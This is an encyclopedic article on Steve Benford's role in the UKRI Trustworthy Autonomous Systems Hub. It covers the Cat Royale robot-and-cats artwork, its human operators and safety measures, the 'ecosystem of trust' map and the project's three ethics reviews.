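# Steve Benford's role in the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

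## Benford's position in the hub and the purpose of its Creative Programme

Steve Benford is a professor of computer science at the University of Nottingham who builds interactive technology with artists and studies how the public responds to it. He worked in the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub, the coordinating centre of a British research programme on machines and software that make decisions with little or no human control. He worked mainly on the hub's Creative Programme, in which artists made new works with robots and showed them to the public. Most of this work's ideas about trust came from two projects: Cat Royale, in which a robot arm played with three cats, and Embodied Trust in TAS, in which disabled dancers moved in physical contact with robots. Blast Theory, a British group of artists, led Cat Royale, and Sarah Whatley of Coventry University led Embodied Trust in TAS.

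### The programme and its aim

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, put about £33 million into the TAS programme. It announced the hub in June 2020, and work began that September, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*. The University of Southampton led the hub, with Nottingham and King's College London as partners. Over four years the programme involved more than 200 researchers at over 20 universities, according to TAS Library's *About Us*.

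These systems range from driverless cars and drones to software that scores credit applications. The hub's definition, which Blast Theory quotes, covers people as well as software and machines, so a robot's operators are part of the system whose trustworthiness is at issue.

The hub wanted autonomous systems to be "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice", but a system can meet one condition without the other. Passengers might refuse to board a driverless shuttle bus that has passed every safety test, while a driver might fall asleep at the wheel of a car whose software can only keep it in lane. Persuading people to trust the technology might fill the shuttle, but it would make the driver's misplaced trust worse. A programme that aims at both conditions therefore has to distinguish between them.

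Published figures for the hub's funding differ. Horizon Digital Economy Research's launch release, *Nottingham experts join drive to establish Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, gives £12 million, rounded from the £11,896,883 grant listed on a University of Nottingham staff page. Eike Schneiders, a researcher in the hub, lists £14,069,722 in *Selected projects*, without a breakdown. Later additions to the grant could account for the extra £2.2 million. The common British practice of paying 80 per cent of a project's full cost does not explain the difference, because it would put the full cost at £14.9 million.

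Sources differ on the number of research nodes, the university teams that each took one aspect of the problem. According to the launch release, there would be seven. Later in 2020 UKRI funded six, which *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists as functionality, governance and regulation, resilience, trust, verifiability and security. In February 2021 UKRI (2021) separately invited bids for up to four grants on responsibility, worth £3 million together, to start in January 2022. Sources that count six nodes leave these grants out, while the TAS Library counts responsibility as the seventh.

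### Benford's roles and his colleagues

The notes to Riley's *AI and the Arts (Featuring Blast Theory)*, a May 2023 episode of the hub's podcast, call Benford "TAS Creative Lead". Coventry University's *Embodied trust in TAS* lists him as a co-investigator on the dance project, which had a £223,574.57 grant from the hub and Whatley as principal investigator. The co-investigator title applies only to that project. His University of Nottingham staff biography, *Steve Benford*, describes him as Dunford Professor of Computer Science and co-founder of the Mixed Reality Laboratory, and mentions no post in the hub.

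Benford worked in a hub directed by Gopal Ramchurn of Southampton. Derek McAuley led the Nottingham part at the launch, and Joel Fischer, also of Nottingham, was research director by 2024. Benford did not have sole charge of the arts, since Alan Chamberlain was the hub's sector lead for the creative industries. Chamberlain and Chris Greenhalgh also led a team of 14 on responsible research and innovation, the practice of anticipating what harm or good research may do. That work included artists, whom Horizon Digital Economy Research's *TAS RRI* describes as a possible bridge between researchers, policymakers and the public.

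### The Creative Programme

The Creative Programme consisted of artist-led projects and residencies. Blast Theory, which described itself as the programme's "ambassadorial lead partner", helped to curate it and made the flagship work to launch it, Cat Royale. Benford had worked with the group since about 1996. The artists in residence included Ali Hossaini, a research fellow in engineering at King's College London and co-founder of National Gallery X.

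On the podcast, Benford gave several reasons for computer scientists to work with artists. He said that artists think of uses for a technology that engineers would not, that they raise questions about society, and that culture deserves computer scientists' attention for its own sake. His most practical reason was speed, because a new medical device may take a decade to reach real users, while a team can develop something for an arts setting in three months and have the public try it.

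The results were shown in London on 5 and 6 March 2024. The TAS Hub's printed programme for the event, *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), lists Benford, Whatley, Matt Adams of Blast Theory and Kate Devlin of King's College London as speakers in a session on "unusual and provocative deployments of robots". That evening Benford played folk music with LOERIC, a computer performer of Irish traditional tunes, and the Carolan guitar, an acoustic instrument with digital additions.

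Marco Amerotti developed LOERIC under the supervision of Benford, Bob Sturm of KTH in Stockholm and Craig Vear of Nottingham. He recounts its history in *LOERIC*, on the website of Somabotics, Benford's later research fellowship. At a Stockholm festival in 2022, Benford accompanied recordings of tunes by FolkRNN, Sturm's neural network, and the computer's playback sounded flat beside the live guitar. Amerotti, then a master's student, looked for ways to let the human player steer the playback. LOERIC reads a tune's score and adds ornaments, dynamics and timing in response to a human musician. When the human plays louder, it can get louder too, or quieter. Amerotti describes it as performing tunes from a score by explicit musical rules, with no machine learning at that stage, although the printed programme also credits it with composing.

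Vear presented two other music projects at the showcase, neither of which was Benford's. He played jazz with Solaris, a trio of AI performers on piano, bass and drum machine, and gave a talk on Jess+. *Towards a Hierarchy of Trust in Human-AI Music-Making* (Hazzard, Vear and Moroz, 2024) describes Jess+ as an AI and robotic arm that improvises with an ensemble.

### How artists lead the research

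Benford's method is called performance-led research in the wild, and he and his collaborators set it out in a 2013 journal article. It begins with an artist's idea for a public work. Researchers help build the technology it needs, and the work then runs before a paying or visiting audience, where it must run reliably for hours or days. Meanwhile, the researchers study the artists' reasons, the labour of keeping the work running and how participants respond. Afterwards they develop concepts, tools and design advice for others to use, sometimes by comparing several works made years apart.

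This kind of research usually starts without a hypothesis. In *How Artists Improvise and Provoke Robotics*, Benford, Garrett and colleagues (2024) recall that the idea of using cats arose about nine months into the project that became Cat Royale. They also report that some reviewers disputed whether findings reached in this way count as knowledge. The reviewers' doubts had some basis, because the people who study these works also helped to make them, and the comparison across works relies, as they say in the paper, on hindsight. Such research can show that something happens between people and a machine, and often how, but it is much weaker at showing how commonly it happens.

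The same paper describes what artists offer robotics under two headings, improvisation and provocation. Its earliest example is the Broncomatic, a fairground ride that the artist Brendan Walker developed with the Nottingham laboratory between 2010 and 2012, well before the hub existed. Riders sat on a commercial mechanical rodeo bull with a breathing sensor strapped round their chest. An automatic programme made the ride steadily harder, while the rider's breathing turned the bull from side to side. Breathing more scored more points but also made the rider more likely to fall off.

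The team automated the bull by building a frame of Lego motors that worked the joystick and speed controls as a human hand would, leaving the bull's own control system unchanged. This was easy to do, but the main reason was to ensure that the ride could never make a movement the manufacturer had ruled out as unsafe. An operator stood by the control box with a red stop button.

Interviews and breathing data showed riders struggling with the machine and their own bodies at the same time. Some held their breath to keep the bull still, knowing that they would soon have to gasp and that the gasp would set it bucking. The Nottingham researchers used this and other works to chart how much control a person gives up to a system against how aware the person is of doing so. Riders could enjoy giving up control because the manufacturer's limits, the cushioned floor and the operator all stayed in place,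 so they did not have to trust the breath-control software alone.

In the 2024 paper, "improvisation" means this kind of making do. An artist who buys a standard robot and promises the public a complete experience must supply everything the robot lacks. Each workaround shows a job that a future machine or a paid member of staff would have to do. Robotics researchers already use hidden humans to imitate functions that a prototype does not yet have, a technique called Wizard of Oz. In the artists' works, the people behind the scenes remain part of the finished production, and Benford and colleagues consider this a more accurate picture of how robots operate outside laboratories.

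Provocation has an ethical side, since people who encounter a robot first hand may start to ask what it is for. The paper also calls for artists to unsettle researchers by questioning whether a robot must always be dependable, safe and transparent, and by treating a machine's limitations as material for their work where an engineer would see faults. This reflects a disagreement about knowledge. Engineers, in the paper's rather broad description, look for the correct solution to a given problem, while artists accept that what people learn depends on their perspective.

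Benford has been most outspoken about the demand that autonomous systems explain themselves. On the podcast, he asked why they should, given that much of the pleasure of art lies in arguing over what it means. Tim Smith-Laing, an art critic who runs a programme at the Royal Academy of Arts, objected that art is safe but a driverless car on a London street is not, so he wants to know how it would choose whom to hit. Benford replied that people are black boxes too, since they explain their actions with whatever account suits the moment and nobody expects them to report on their neurons. Smith-Laing accepted this point.

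The reply answers the demand for a complete mechanical explanation, but it does little to address Smith-Laing's worry. A human driver who hits someone can still be held accountable, and a court would not accept an explanation that merely suits the moment. Benford is more careful in print. In *Five Provocations for a More Creative TAS*, Benford, Hazzard and colleagues (2023) urge designers to look beyond explanation to interpretation and beyond caution to play, but they accept that accident investigations or liability disputes may need ordinary explanations. This leaves the narrower and more defensible claim that explanation and caution should not govern every design choice, least of all for machines that people will live and play with at home.

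### Whether the art was publicity

A sceptic may suspect that a technology programme employs artists to make the technology likeable, and the hub's own documents give that suspicion some support. Horizon's project page opens with genetically modified crops and fracking as examples of how public opinion can affect an industry, and it calls the hub a "shop window" for the programme. In the launch release, McAuley said that autonomous systems can deliver their benefits "only with adoption", and a government minister spoke of raising people's confidence. The hub's partners included BAE Systems, Boeing, Thales and Microsoft Research. Benford and his co-authors acknowledge that Cat Royale was funded mainly as public engagement. Hossaini went further on the podcast, describing an "AI gallery" at National Gallery X as a British Council for AI, after the body that promotes British culture abroad,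 and saying that art builds trust.

The artists' stated intentions suggest otherwise. Adams told the podcast that Blast Theory has always looked for the hidden drawbacks of "new shiny toys", and he endorsed the researcher Kate Crawford's complaint that talk of AI ethics crowds out talk of regulation. *Five Provocations* cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's view that audiences do not expect artists to act on their behalf, but do expect sincerity and feel betrayed when an artist sells out. By that standard, a commission is acceptable unless the artist bends the work to please whoever paid for it.

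But the sceptic is worried about the art's effects, however sincere the artists are. A critical work can still make robots familiar, and people may mistake familiarity for trust. According to the 2024 paper, artistic provocation "fostered public reflection", but the paper includes no measure of whether audiences became more willing to rely on a robot, or better able to tell when they should. Smith-Laing's remark about safety points to another difficulty. People encounter the robot in an artwork under close supervision, which a product in their own home may lack. The Broncomatic's operator stood beside the ride with a hand near the button. If a work hides such staff, its audience may credit the robot with safety that the staff provide.

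## Cat Royale: using a robot that plays with cats to ask about trust

Viewers of Cat Royale watched film of a robot arm playing with three cats. The work depended on the artists and a robot operator, who worked unseen behind a one-way mirror. The artists used the cats as stand-ins for a loved one, and asked viewers whether they would trust a robot to care for one. In *Cat Royale*, a short paper on the work as an inquiry into trust, Adams, Tandavanitj and colleagues (2025) give reasons for answering either way. Care robots might fill gaps in strained social care, but they might also replace human contact, put people out of work or prove unsafe.

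In the University of Nottingham press release *Cats purrfectly demonstrate what it takes to trust robots* (2024), Benford said that the project was at first glance about designing a robot to enrich the lives of a family of cats. Underneath, he said, it explored what would have to be in place before people could trust a robot with those they love, and perhaps with their own care. Before the run, he had written on Blast Theory's website that "this is an artwork not a science lab" and that the team would not be able to generalise from these cats to others.

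Blast Theory created the artwork, and the 2024 press release credits Benford with leading the research. An earlier release from the University of Nottingham, *Are cats and AI the puurrrrfect partnership?* (2023), credits him more specifically with leading the design and programming of the robot arm.

The robot's job was also narrower than the question suggests. It offered games and the occasional treat, while a Cat Welfare Officer controlled the cats' food, water, warmth and light. *Tangles* (2025), a later paper that uses Cat Royale as an example, describes the audience as considering when they would trust a robot to play with cats, which is closer to what the work could test.

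### Why cats, and why a "utopia"

The project aimed to raise the matter of trust with the public and to find out whether a robot could successfully play with cats, according to Benford, Mancini and colleagues (2024) in *Charting Ethical Tensions in Multispecies Technology Research through Beneficiary-Epistemology Space*.

Cats suited both goals. Many owners already use automatic feeders, cat flaps and mechanical toys, and videos of cats riding robot vacuum cleaners are popular online, so the idea needed little explaining. Hartley, Ho and colleagues (2026) add in *Cat Royale Comprehensive Dataset* that cats are independent, somewhat enigmatic, and the right size and temperament to meet a small robot arm safely. Cats can also walk away from a game they dislike, which gave the team a visible but crude sign of how well the robot was doing.

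The artists called the enclosure a "utopia", a deliberately ambiguous term. They used it to promise luxury and to make viewers ask what a utopia for cats would be like and whether a robot belonged in one. Matt Adams of Blast Theory said in the 2023 press release that new technologies "promise new utopias while extracting hidden costs". In *Cat Royale*, a one-page magazine piece, Schneiders, Benford and colleagues (2024) asked readers whether it would be good for people if AI could satisfy all their desires all the time.

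The team built the enclosure in Britain, in a style inspired by the designer Verner Panton's 1970s interiors. It had high perches, dens, raised walkways, a scratching post, a water fountain and enough feeding stations to keep the cats from competing for food. The robot arm in the middle, a Kinova Gen3 lite, had a reach of 76 centimetres and could lift only half a kilogram. The team chose a weak arm with a short reach so that it could do little harm and the cats could easily escape it.

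### One cycle of play

*Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans* (Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues, 2024), the main research paper on the project, describes a typical game from the ninth day. At 17:47 the decision engine, the software that learned the cats' preferences, proposed a game for Ghostbuster, the father of the other two cats, with a "helicopter", a small feathered propeller on a string. The lead artist could reject a proposal and ask for another, but this one went ahead.

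The robot operator then pressed a dead man's switch, a button that let the arm move only while the operator held it down. The arm took the helicopter from its rack and swung it towards the centre of the room. Pumpkin pounced about a minute later and Ghostbuster joined in, while Clover watched from a den under the ceiling. The arm dragged the toy around for several minutes, lifted it for Ghostbuster to jump at, and put it back at 17:54, after he had lost interest.

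After each game the artists scored every cat on the Participation in Play scale, an established measure from 0, for a cat that shows no interest or retreats, to 5, for one that plays enthusiastically around the room. They entered the scores into the decision engine, which used them to update a "happiness" percentage for each cat. The Cat Welfare Officer had set the starting percentages from her assessment of the cats. Ghostbuster's went up by 3 per cent after the helicopter game. The team treated engagement in play as a proxy for happiness, a choice that is open to dispute.

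The engine had to balance trying games to find out how the cats would respond with repeating games that had gone well. In the first days it had little or no data, so it proposed activities at random. As scores came in, it more often proposed activities that had raised a particular cat's score, while keeping some variety. Computer scientists call this a shift from exploration to exploitation.

The engine had little data to learn from. The robot offered more than 50 types of game and carried out more than 500 activities, or about ten trials of each type on average, and the operator was adding new movements every day. Schneiders and colleagues do not report whether the engine's later choices scored better than its early random ones. They write only that a future robot may be able to learn the preferences of individual cats, which is much more cautious than the publicity.

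### How much the robot did by itself

The artists rejected 226 of the engine's proposals, roughly three in ten, while about 500 activities went ahead. They rejected some games as repetitive and one because it was likely to make the arm fail and need restarting. They also turned down a ball game because an earlier ball had blocked the tube, and a meat stick because Clover had already eaten enough treats. On 17 occasions they asked for a particular game themselves, once because Clover was looking at the ball run. The engine had no information about the blocked tube, and each rejection left it with one fewer score to learn from.

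The team had planned for more automation. In *Cat Royale*, a case study of artist-led AI research, Cao, Tandavanitj and colleagues (2025) recall early ideas for a computer vision system that would predict when a cat was about to pounce or judge how happily it was playing, and for a robot that might generate new movements. But nobody had suitable footage of cats playing with robots, the safety requirements were strict and the deadline was close, so people did most of this work. The artists scored the play by hand and devised new movements, and the arm followed prerecorded sequences. Cao and colleagues conclude that "the intelligence behind the robot was largely human, not artificial". They call the recommender "rule-based", although other accounts call it machine learning.

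The machine's two main tasks were therefore to suggest the next game and move the arm through a prepared sequence. The vision system could also tell the cats apart and locate them in the room. After the run, Cao and colleagues trained a new model on the footage to recognise each cat. It found about 82 per cent of the cats' appearances, and about 71 per cent of its identifications were correct. A better model could no doubt improve on those figures, but this one sometimes mistook a toy for Pumpkin, so it could not have been relied on to stop the arm when necessary.

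### Twelve days in the enclosure

The three cats spent two three-hour sessions a day in the enclosure for twelve days. Over those 72 hours, the robot offered a game about once every nine minutes. Every 15 minutes, the welfare officer scored each cat's stress from its face, posture and voice, on a seven-point scale from "fully relaxed" to "terrified".

The team never had to withdraw a cat because of stress or injury, and never needed the emergency stop to keep one safe. The cats waited at the door, apparently to be let in, and usually came down from their perches to play for several minutes at a time. The welfare officer and the owner both thought the cats enjoyed it. Daniel Mills of the University of Lincoln, an adviser on animal behaviour, said in the 2023 press release that the cats seemed to have grown closer to one another and that their relationship with people had not weakened.

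In one mishap, on the third day, the arm was carrying a feather boa past the ball run when the boa caught on one of the pipes. If the arm had kept going, it could have broken the pipes, which might have fallen on the cats. The operator let go of the switch to stop the arm, then freed the boa using six on-screen sliders, one for each joint, and finished the game. After the session, the team shortened the stick that held the boa so that it would clear the pipes.

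On the tenth day, Clover discovered that she could overpower one of the robot arm's joints by pulling a toy from a certain angle. The arm dropped, and the control screen showed an error that the operator had to acknowledge before doing anything else, so for a moment no human could move the robot. Clover kept attacking her favourite toy, an orange bird, until she tore it loose. As she dragged it off, its string caught on the water fountain and tipped the fountain over.

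Schneiders and colleagues see a benefit for Clover here, because she could finish a hunt by carrying off her prey, which a cat chasing an image on a screen cannot do. But the episode complicates the question of trust, because the dead man's switch protected the cats from the robot's movements but gave the operator no control over the arm when a cat was pulling it. The episode was harmless because the arm was weak and the toy was soft.

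The safety record is encouraging, but it comes from one family of three cats that knew each other well and had spent five days getting used to the place. The researchers did not formally test whether the project succeeded, and they do not publish the stress scores. The artists who scored the cats' play also needed the cats to play, because the artwork would have failed if they had ignored the robot. Schneiders and colleagues call Cat Royale an "existence proof", which is about right, because it shows that with a good deal of help a robot arm can repeatedly engage some cats in what looks like natural play.

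### Designing the room as well as the robot

*Designing Multispecies Worlds* mainly argues that a robot's setting deserves as much design as the robot itself. The paper calls this setting the "robot world", meaning the room, objects and people around the robot. It organises the physical part using a scheme from the writer Stewart Brand, who divided a building into layers that change at different speeds. Benford and Tom Rodden had applied the same scheme to technology in the home in 2003. The three layers that matter most here are the loose "stuff" in a room, its layout, and services such as power and access for repairs.

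The toys are the best example of "stuff". The arm never needed to touch a cat, because it held a string, a feather or a toy bird on the end of a stick. String moves in lively, unpredictable ways that would be hard to program. The cats could safely bite and claw the toys, and mostly ignored the arm while they did. Toys made collisions more likely but also much softer. However, they left the robot exposed by giving Clover something to pull on.

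The room's layout let the cats choose whether to go near the robot arm. They could watch it from high walkways and perches beyond its reach and decide when to come down. Food, litter trays and beds were also out of its reach, so no cat had to go near the robot to eat or sleep. This affects how the results can be interpreted, because a cat that came down to play could have stayed away. The robot's toys were kept on raised racks where the cats could not get at them.

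The authors also discuss other robots. Hospitals that use Moxi, a delivery robot, put stickers on their doors so that it can operate them correctly. Robot lawnmowers have badly injured hedgehogs in gardens that nobody had designed for both. In the 2024 press release, the university concluded that anyone who wants a robot to look after loved ones will probably have to redesign their home.

The twelve days support this argument. When the boa hit the pipe, the lasting fix was a shorter stick, with no change to the arm's software. But the team never tried the same robot in a bare room, or a different robot in the same enclosure, so the project can't show that the world matters as much as the robot. The team also started with an empty space, which few households can do. Schneiders and colleagues accept that the arrangement is too large, expensive and dependent on staff to move into people's homes,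 and they leave open whether a robot could have the same effect there.

### Exhibitions, awards and audience research

Cat Royale opened at the World Science Festival in Brisbane, which ran from 22 March to 2 April 2023. A vision mixer cut between eight cameras and added captions about the next game or a change in a cat's happiness score. Blast Theory says this time-delayed stream had an audience of over 400,000. It was shown on a screen in Queen Street Mall, a shopping street, so the total may include many people who only glanced at it.

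The artists then edited the footage into a film of about eight hours. It showed at Science Gallery London from June 2023 to January 2024, and afterwards in Cardiff, Taipei and Warsaw. The project won a 2024 People's Voice Webby, an award for internet work. *Designing Multispecies Worlds* won a best paper award at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Schneiders's web page on the project, *Cat Royale*, also lists a 2025 "Digital Dozen" award for storytelling from Columbia University.

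None of this shows what viewers concluded about trust. The award-winning paper leaves out the public's reaction to the film. Blast Theory posted a questionnaire for people who had seen the work in Brisbane. Science Gallery London's *Cat Royale* page invited visitors to take a survey on how they felt about AI for care in the home, which Kate Devlin of King's College London designed. In 2025 Adams and colleagues wrote that a systematic analysis of the audience's response was still under way.

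In July 2026, Schneiders, Benford, Devlin and two colleagues presented *Provoking Public Reflection on Robotics and AI through Cat Royale* at a London conference on creativity. According to the announcement by Somabotics (2026), the paper is about how the work prompts people who see it to think about the ethics of robots and their effects on society. The announcement gives no figures.

Hartley and colleagues, including Benford, later put the footage to a use that nobody had planned. They turned more than 500 hours of it into a dataset for training computer vision systems, with 20,000 images in which the outline of each cat is marked. The project had lacked such data for its own vision system when it began. The researchers hope the dataset will help people build systems that monitor animals' welfare.

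### Whether viewers were judging an AI

Blast Theory's website describes "a robot arm controlled by an AI". Science Gallery London told visitors that a computer vision system and human observers measured the cats' happiness, although the artists scored it by hand during the run. Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge that the team designed the robot to make the audience think it was playing with the cats by itself. A viewer who saw three contented cats and decided that an AI could be trusted with them would have credited the software with the operator's reflexes and the artists' judgement.

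The team was open about the staff's role. Blast Theory explains on its website that a person approves each game and that the arm stops if nobody is holding the switch. In *TAS for Cats*, written before the results were in, Schneiders, Chamberlain and colleagues (2023) list exposing the human labour behind supposedly automatic systems as one of the project's merits. But people would learn this only by reading about the work. Someone who stopped at the screen in Brisbane for five minutes would have seen a robot, some cats and a caption about happiness.

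The 2024 paper gives other reasons for keeping people involved, and rejects the obvious view that they were filling gaps in a prototype and that better technology will replace them. People keep pets because they like looking after them, and a machine that took over the care could weaken the bond. The paper suggests that a better design would combine a robot's slow, patient movements with a person's ability to read an animal's mood and improvise. It also argues that someone has to be responsible for the animal's welfare, and that people are needed to untangle the string and pick up the fountain, because cats don't stay within the robot's limits or clear up the mess they make.

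The point about responsibility is the strongest of these, since it would hold however capable the robot became. Shared play is appealing, but people would most likely buy such a robot for the hours when they are out. For those hours, the authors propose that owners watch recordings later and rate the games to help train the system. That might improve future games, but an owner watching in the evening could not have freed the feather boa on the third day, when the operator prevented an accident by letting go of a button as soon as the boa touched the pipe.

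## Trust beyond the robot: the people, rules and reviews around it

The operator who freed the feather boa was at the controls because other people had decided that someone must hold down the switch whenever the arm moved. Benford and his collaborators use the term "ecosystem of trust" for the people, organisations, rules and reviews on which trust in a robot depends. This ecosystem is distinct from the machine's reliability. A more reliable arm would not have prevented the snag, because the arm was following its sequence correctly when the boa caught on the pipe. The ecosystem also extends beyond the robot world to people far from the enclosure, such as the committee members who could have stopped the project before it began.

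Other researchers had already used the phrase. *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)* (2023) applies it to new technology in general, whereas Benford's version began as a map of a single robot. The paper treats trust among people, institutions, machines and even natural surroundings as necessary for them to work together.

### Five layers, from the enclosure to the public

In *Charting the Ecosystem of Trust in Cat Royale*, Benford, Barnard and colleagues (2025) define trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another. Trustworthiness is whatever about the other party makes this willingness possible. They studied a real production partly because people in a laboratory may feel safe whatever the robot does.

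The team went back over Cat Royale and listed everyone and everything that had helped to make the robot trustworthy. They sorted the list with an "onion model" by John Wilson and Sarah Sharples, one of the co-authors, which puts people and their tools at the centre and the workplace around them. In *Presenting Cat Royale*, Barnard calls the resulting general map the team's main contribution to social robotics.

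The first layer, at the centre, is the enclosure, where the team had to consider whether the robot and the cats would harm each other. The second is the control room, with the operator, an artist, the welfare officer and the vision mixer. The third is the artists' studio, where a "toy wrangler" maintained more than 50 attachments and the team met daily to review the previous day. The studio's doors were locked to stop the cats from escaping and to keep out strangers, because the team feared hostile visitors. The fourth layer includes the software developers, the animal experts, a panel of audience members, three ethics committees and a press agency with a crisis plan. The fifth consists of audiences and the media.

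To apply the map to other robots, the authors rename its layers personal workspace, orchestration, wider workplace, organisational culture and public sphere. The public sphere includes regulators and people who happen to meet a delivery robot on the street. The authors suggest that the public may decide in the long term whether robots are trustworthy. But the hub distinguishes being trustworthy from being trusted, and by that distinction the public can settle only whether a robot is trusted.

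The map shows where people stood more clearly than how trust passed between them. Schneiders and colleagues described that trust more specifically in their 2023 paper. The artists, the owner, the welfare officer and the audience all had to trust the system with the cats, and the artists also had to trust it to produce something worth watching. The owner consented on the cats' behalf, and the welfare officer judged from the cats' behaviour whether they were still willing. The audience could not check either judgement, so they had to rely on both.

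*Workshop Report 2* (Drury, Miles and colleagues, 2024) describes a March 2024 workshop where Benford showed early sketches of the map. The map was then meant to trace "trust trajectories" between the parties, though participants wondered whether a single line would be too simple. Governance was in the outermost ring, but by 2025 the map placed the committees further in, beside the developers and advisers. The new position suits the part they played in shaping the project, but it makes them look less like an outside check.

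Benford and colleagues do not offer the map as a "cook book", and they never tested what would happen if a layer were missing. The map also groups together very different kinds of work, because a welfare officer makes the robot safer for cats while a press agency mainly affects what people think of it.

### Three committees

The team has described the ethics review more fully than any other part of the ecosystem. In *Charting Ethical Tensions in Multispecies Technology Research through Beneficiary-Epistemology Space*, Benford and his co-authors say the review took 18 months. Drury and colleagues say 15 months, and Schneiders and colleagues say nine. The figures may differ because the longest includes the team's own discussions before it submitted any application.

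The proposal went first to the University of Nottingham's Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body. Such bodies oversee animal research across the country and weigh its scientific benefit against the harm to the animals. They apply the "3Rs": replace animals where possible, reduce their number to the minimum needed for the statistics, and refine procedures to limit suffering. These criteria were a poor fit for an artwork that involved three cats and had no hypothesis. One adviser remarked informally that the proposal named cat welfare as its main goal but "could be read as being primarily an art installation".

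The body turned down the first formal application because "there was no clear experimental design" and the team had not made clear what data it would collect. In response, the team rewrote its objectives to balance the benefits to cats and people. It explained that the project was both an artwork and a technology developed through repeated trials with its users, including cats, and would not test hypotheses about feline behaviour.

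On the second attempt, the body let the team introduce cats to the robot, asked for updates, and accepted that much of the data would be subjective. Its members still worried about the line between art and science and about damage to the university's reputation. In response, the team made the artists and the principal investigator its public contacts, kept the other researchers anonymous during filming, took media training and briefed the press office. These changes mainly concerned publicity, but Schneiders and colleagues also credit the body with encouraging the team to involve animal experts and write detailed welfare procedures.

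The Computer Science Research Ethics Committee then reviewed the parts of the project that involved people. It asked about the design of interviews and surveys, the privacy of people who posted on social media, and whether welfare experts would be on site. It also saw a risk to the reputation of the university and other researchers in autonomous systems. Its members wrote that protests about these cats might widen to "AI being forced onto animals without their consent (and humans are next)". They asked the team to consider whether its own framing would provoke such a reaction.

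This was a fair question, given the artists' talk of a "utopia". The team replied with a document on how artists use ambiguity, and promised to be unambiguous about its efforts to give the cats a good time. The committee approved the human side of the project. It was still concerned about the cats and about wider risks to the university, which were outside its remit. Discussions in the Faculty of Science led to a third review.

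The veterinary school's Committee for Animals and Research Ethics reviewed the project in the last month of development. Its members asked mostly practical questions, including how much time the cats would have to get used to the enclosure, whether anyone would monitor them outside it, whether they already lived together and how well trained the welfare officer was. The team added the answers to its Cat Welfare Protocol without much difficulty.

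It was harder to decide whether the cats should be free to leave through a door. Everyone agreed that a frightened cat must come out at once, but it was less clear what to do about a bored one. Researchers in animal-computer interaction, who study technology from the animal's side, hold that an animal should be able to withdraw its consent, which was a reason to have a cat door. But the space outside was narrow, dark and full of cables and computers, and someone might leave its outer door open. The team also wanted to keep the artwork running. After considerable discussion, it kept the door closed during each three-hour session, but the welfare officer or the owner could have a cat taken out.

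The cats could therefore walk away from the robot but not leave the room. This weakens the evidence of their enthusiasm, because a cat that is shut in may play partly because it has nothing better to do. The authors concede that the closed door prevented the cats from expressing anything by coming and going. A cat door into a safe second room would have dealt with the cables, though not with the risk of an empty stage. The authors do not mention whether anyone proposed one.

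The veterinary committee's last concern was that the public and other scientists would mistake Cat Royale for a study of animal behaviour. It asked the team to present the project as a "one-off exercise" whose results could not be generalised to other cats, including cats living alone, other breeds and other social groups. The committee and the team agreed the wording of the website and press releases. Benford's "not a science lab" disclaimer on Blast Theory's website fits that request. The publicity was less careful a year later, in May 2024, when the University of Nottingham announced new research suggesting that "it takes more than a carefully designed robot to care for your cat".

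### What counts as a happy cat

Team members were already disagreeing over evidence before any committee saw the proposal. The artists wanted the system to measure the cats' happiness, an idea they liked because it was ambiguous and provocative. On their website they note how much people disagree about what happiness is, "let alone whether computers can measure it or increase it". The computer scientists wanted something they could easily build. The animal researchers doubted that a single, simple measure of happiness could be scientifically valid.

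The team settled on the play scores, reasoning that they best represented the AI's own view of happiness. The robot's task was to make cats happy by playing with them, so it treated a playing cat as a happy one. This avoids the scientific objection because the team no longer claims to measure how the cats felt. It also makes the scores nearly circular, since a cat dozing contentedly in a den would count as a failure.

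Blast Theory had hoped that the vision system would learn 40 kinds of cat behaviour and eventually recognise happiness, and dozens of volunteers helped to watch more than 10,000 video clips to train it. But Nick Tandavanitj of Blast Theory told the 2024 workshop that several vision specialists and the cat behaviour expert had left for other jobs. The finished system could not read emotion from the cats' faces.

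According to Drury and colleagues, workshop participants regarded the happiness scale as useless without context, baseline measures or scientific comparison, and saw the score as a way to provoke reflection. The team's document for the computer science committee had cited deliberate over-precision as an artistic technique, and a cat's happiness expressed as a percentage is a good example. The technique works only on viewers who notice that the figure is absurd, and others may take it for a measurement.

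### Charting who benefits and what counts as knowledge

Benford and his co-authors later concluded that two questions lay behind most of these disputes: who benefits from the research, and what counts as valid knowledge. They used these questions as the dimensions of a chart they call beneficiary-epistemology space.

The first dimension divides the research's stakeholders, including anyone who bears its risks, into humans and animals. The second runs between positivist and interpretivist views of knowledge. Positivists seek objective knowledge through observation and test it by experiment. Interpretivists accept the beliefs of individuals and communities as knowledge, and hold that researchers can never be fully objective because they are part of what they study.

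Cat Royale covers the interpretivist half of the chart because it was meant to make people think and to give cats something to play with. The computer science committee mostly handles research for human benefit and was used to artists and designers, but it had no experience of animals. The veterinary committee deals with research that usually benefits animals and uses scientific methods. The animal welfare body covers all animal research at the university, but its approach comes mainly from medicine, where scientists use animals as instruments for human benefit.

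This explains why the computer scientists could accept the method but could not judge the treatment of the cats, while the vets shared the team's concern for the cats but distrusted the method. It also explains why the team found harms easier to discuss than benefits. Anyone can recognise an injured cat, but whether an artwork's benefits justify some risk depends on whether one accepts the kind of knowledge it produces.

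The authors drew the chart in hindsight from a single project and decided themselves where to place the committees on it. They cover animals thoroughly, including the cats' siblings, who missed them, and the artists' dog, which they banned from the studio. The chart is less precise about people. It puts a gallery visitor and a university worried about its reputation in the same category, although their interests may conflict.

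For future projects they recommend an advisory panel from the start, with artists, animal researchers and perhaps members of the ethics committees, who would then take no part in the formal review. In the longer term they would like universities to set up committees that specialise in research on people, animals and computers together.

### Whom the approval protected

Some social scientists suspect that universities use ethics review to protect themselves from embarrassment, lawsuits and lost funding. *Charting Ethical Tensions* quotes Mitch Librett and Dina Perrone, who in 2010 called bureaucratic process a "serendipitous device to frustrate and deter" work that threatens an institution's reputation or income. Barry Brown and colleagues argued in 2016 that review boards delay and damage research out of proportion to any harm they prevent. After four projects with vulnerable people, Cosmin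 Munteanu and colleagues found that dialogue with boards had led to satisfactory results, and they urged researchers to treat the boards as partners.

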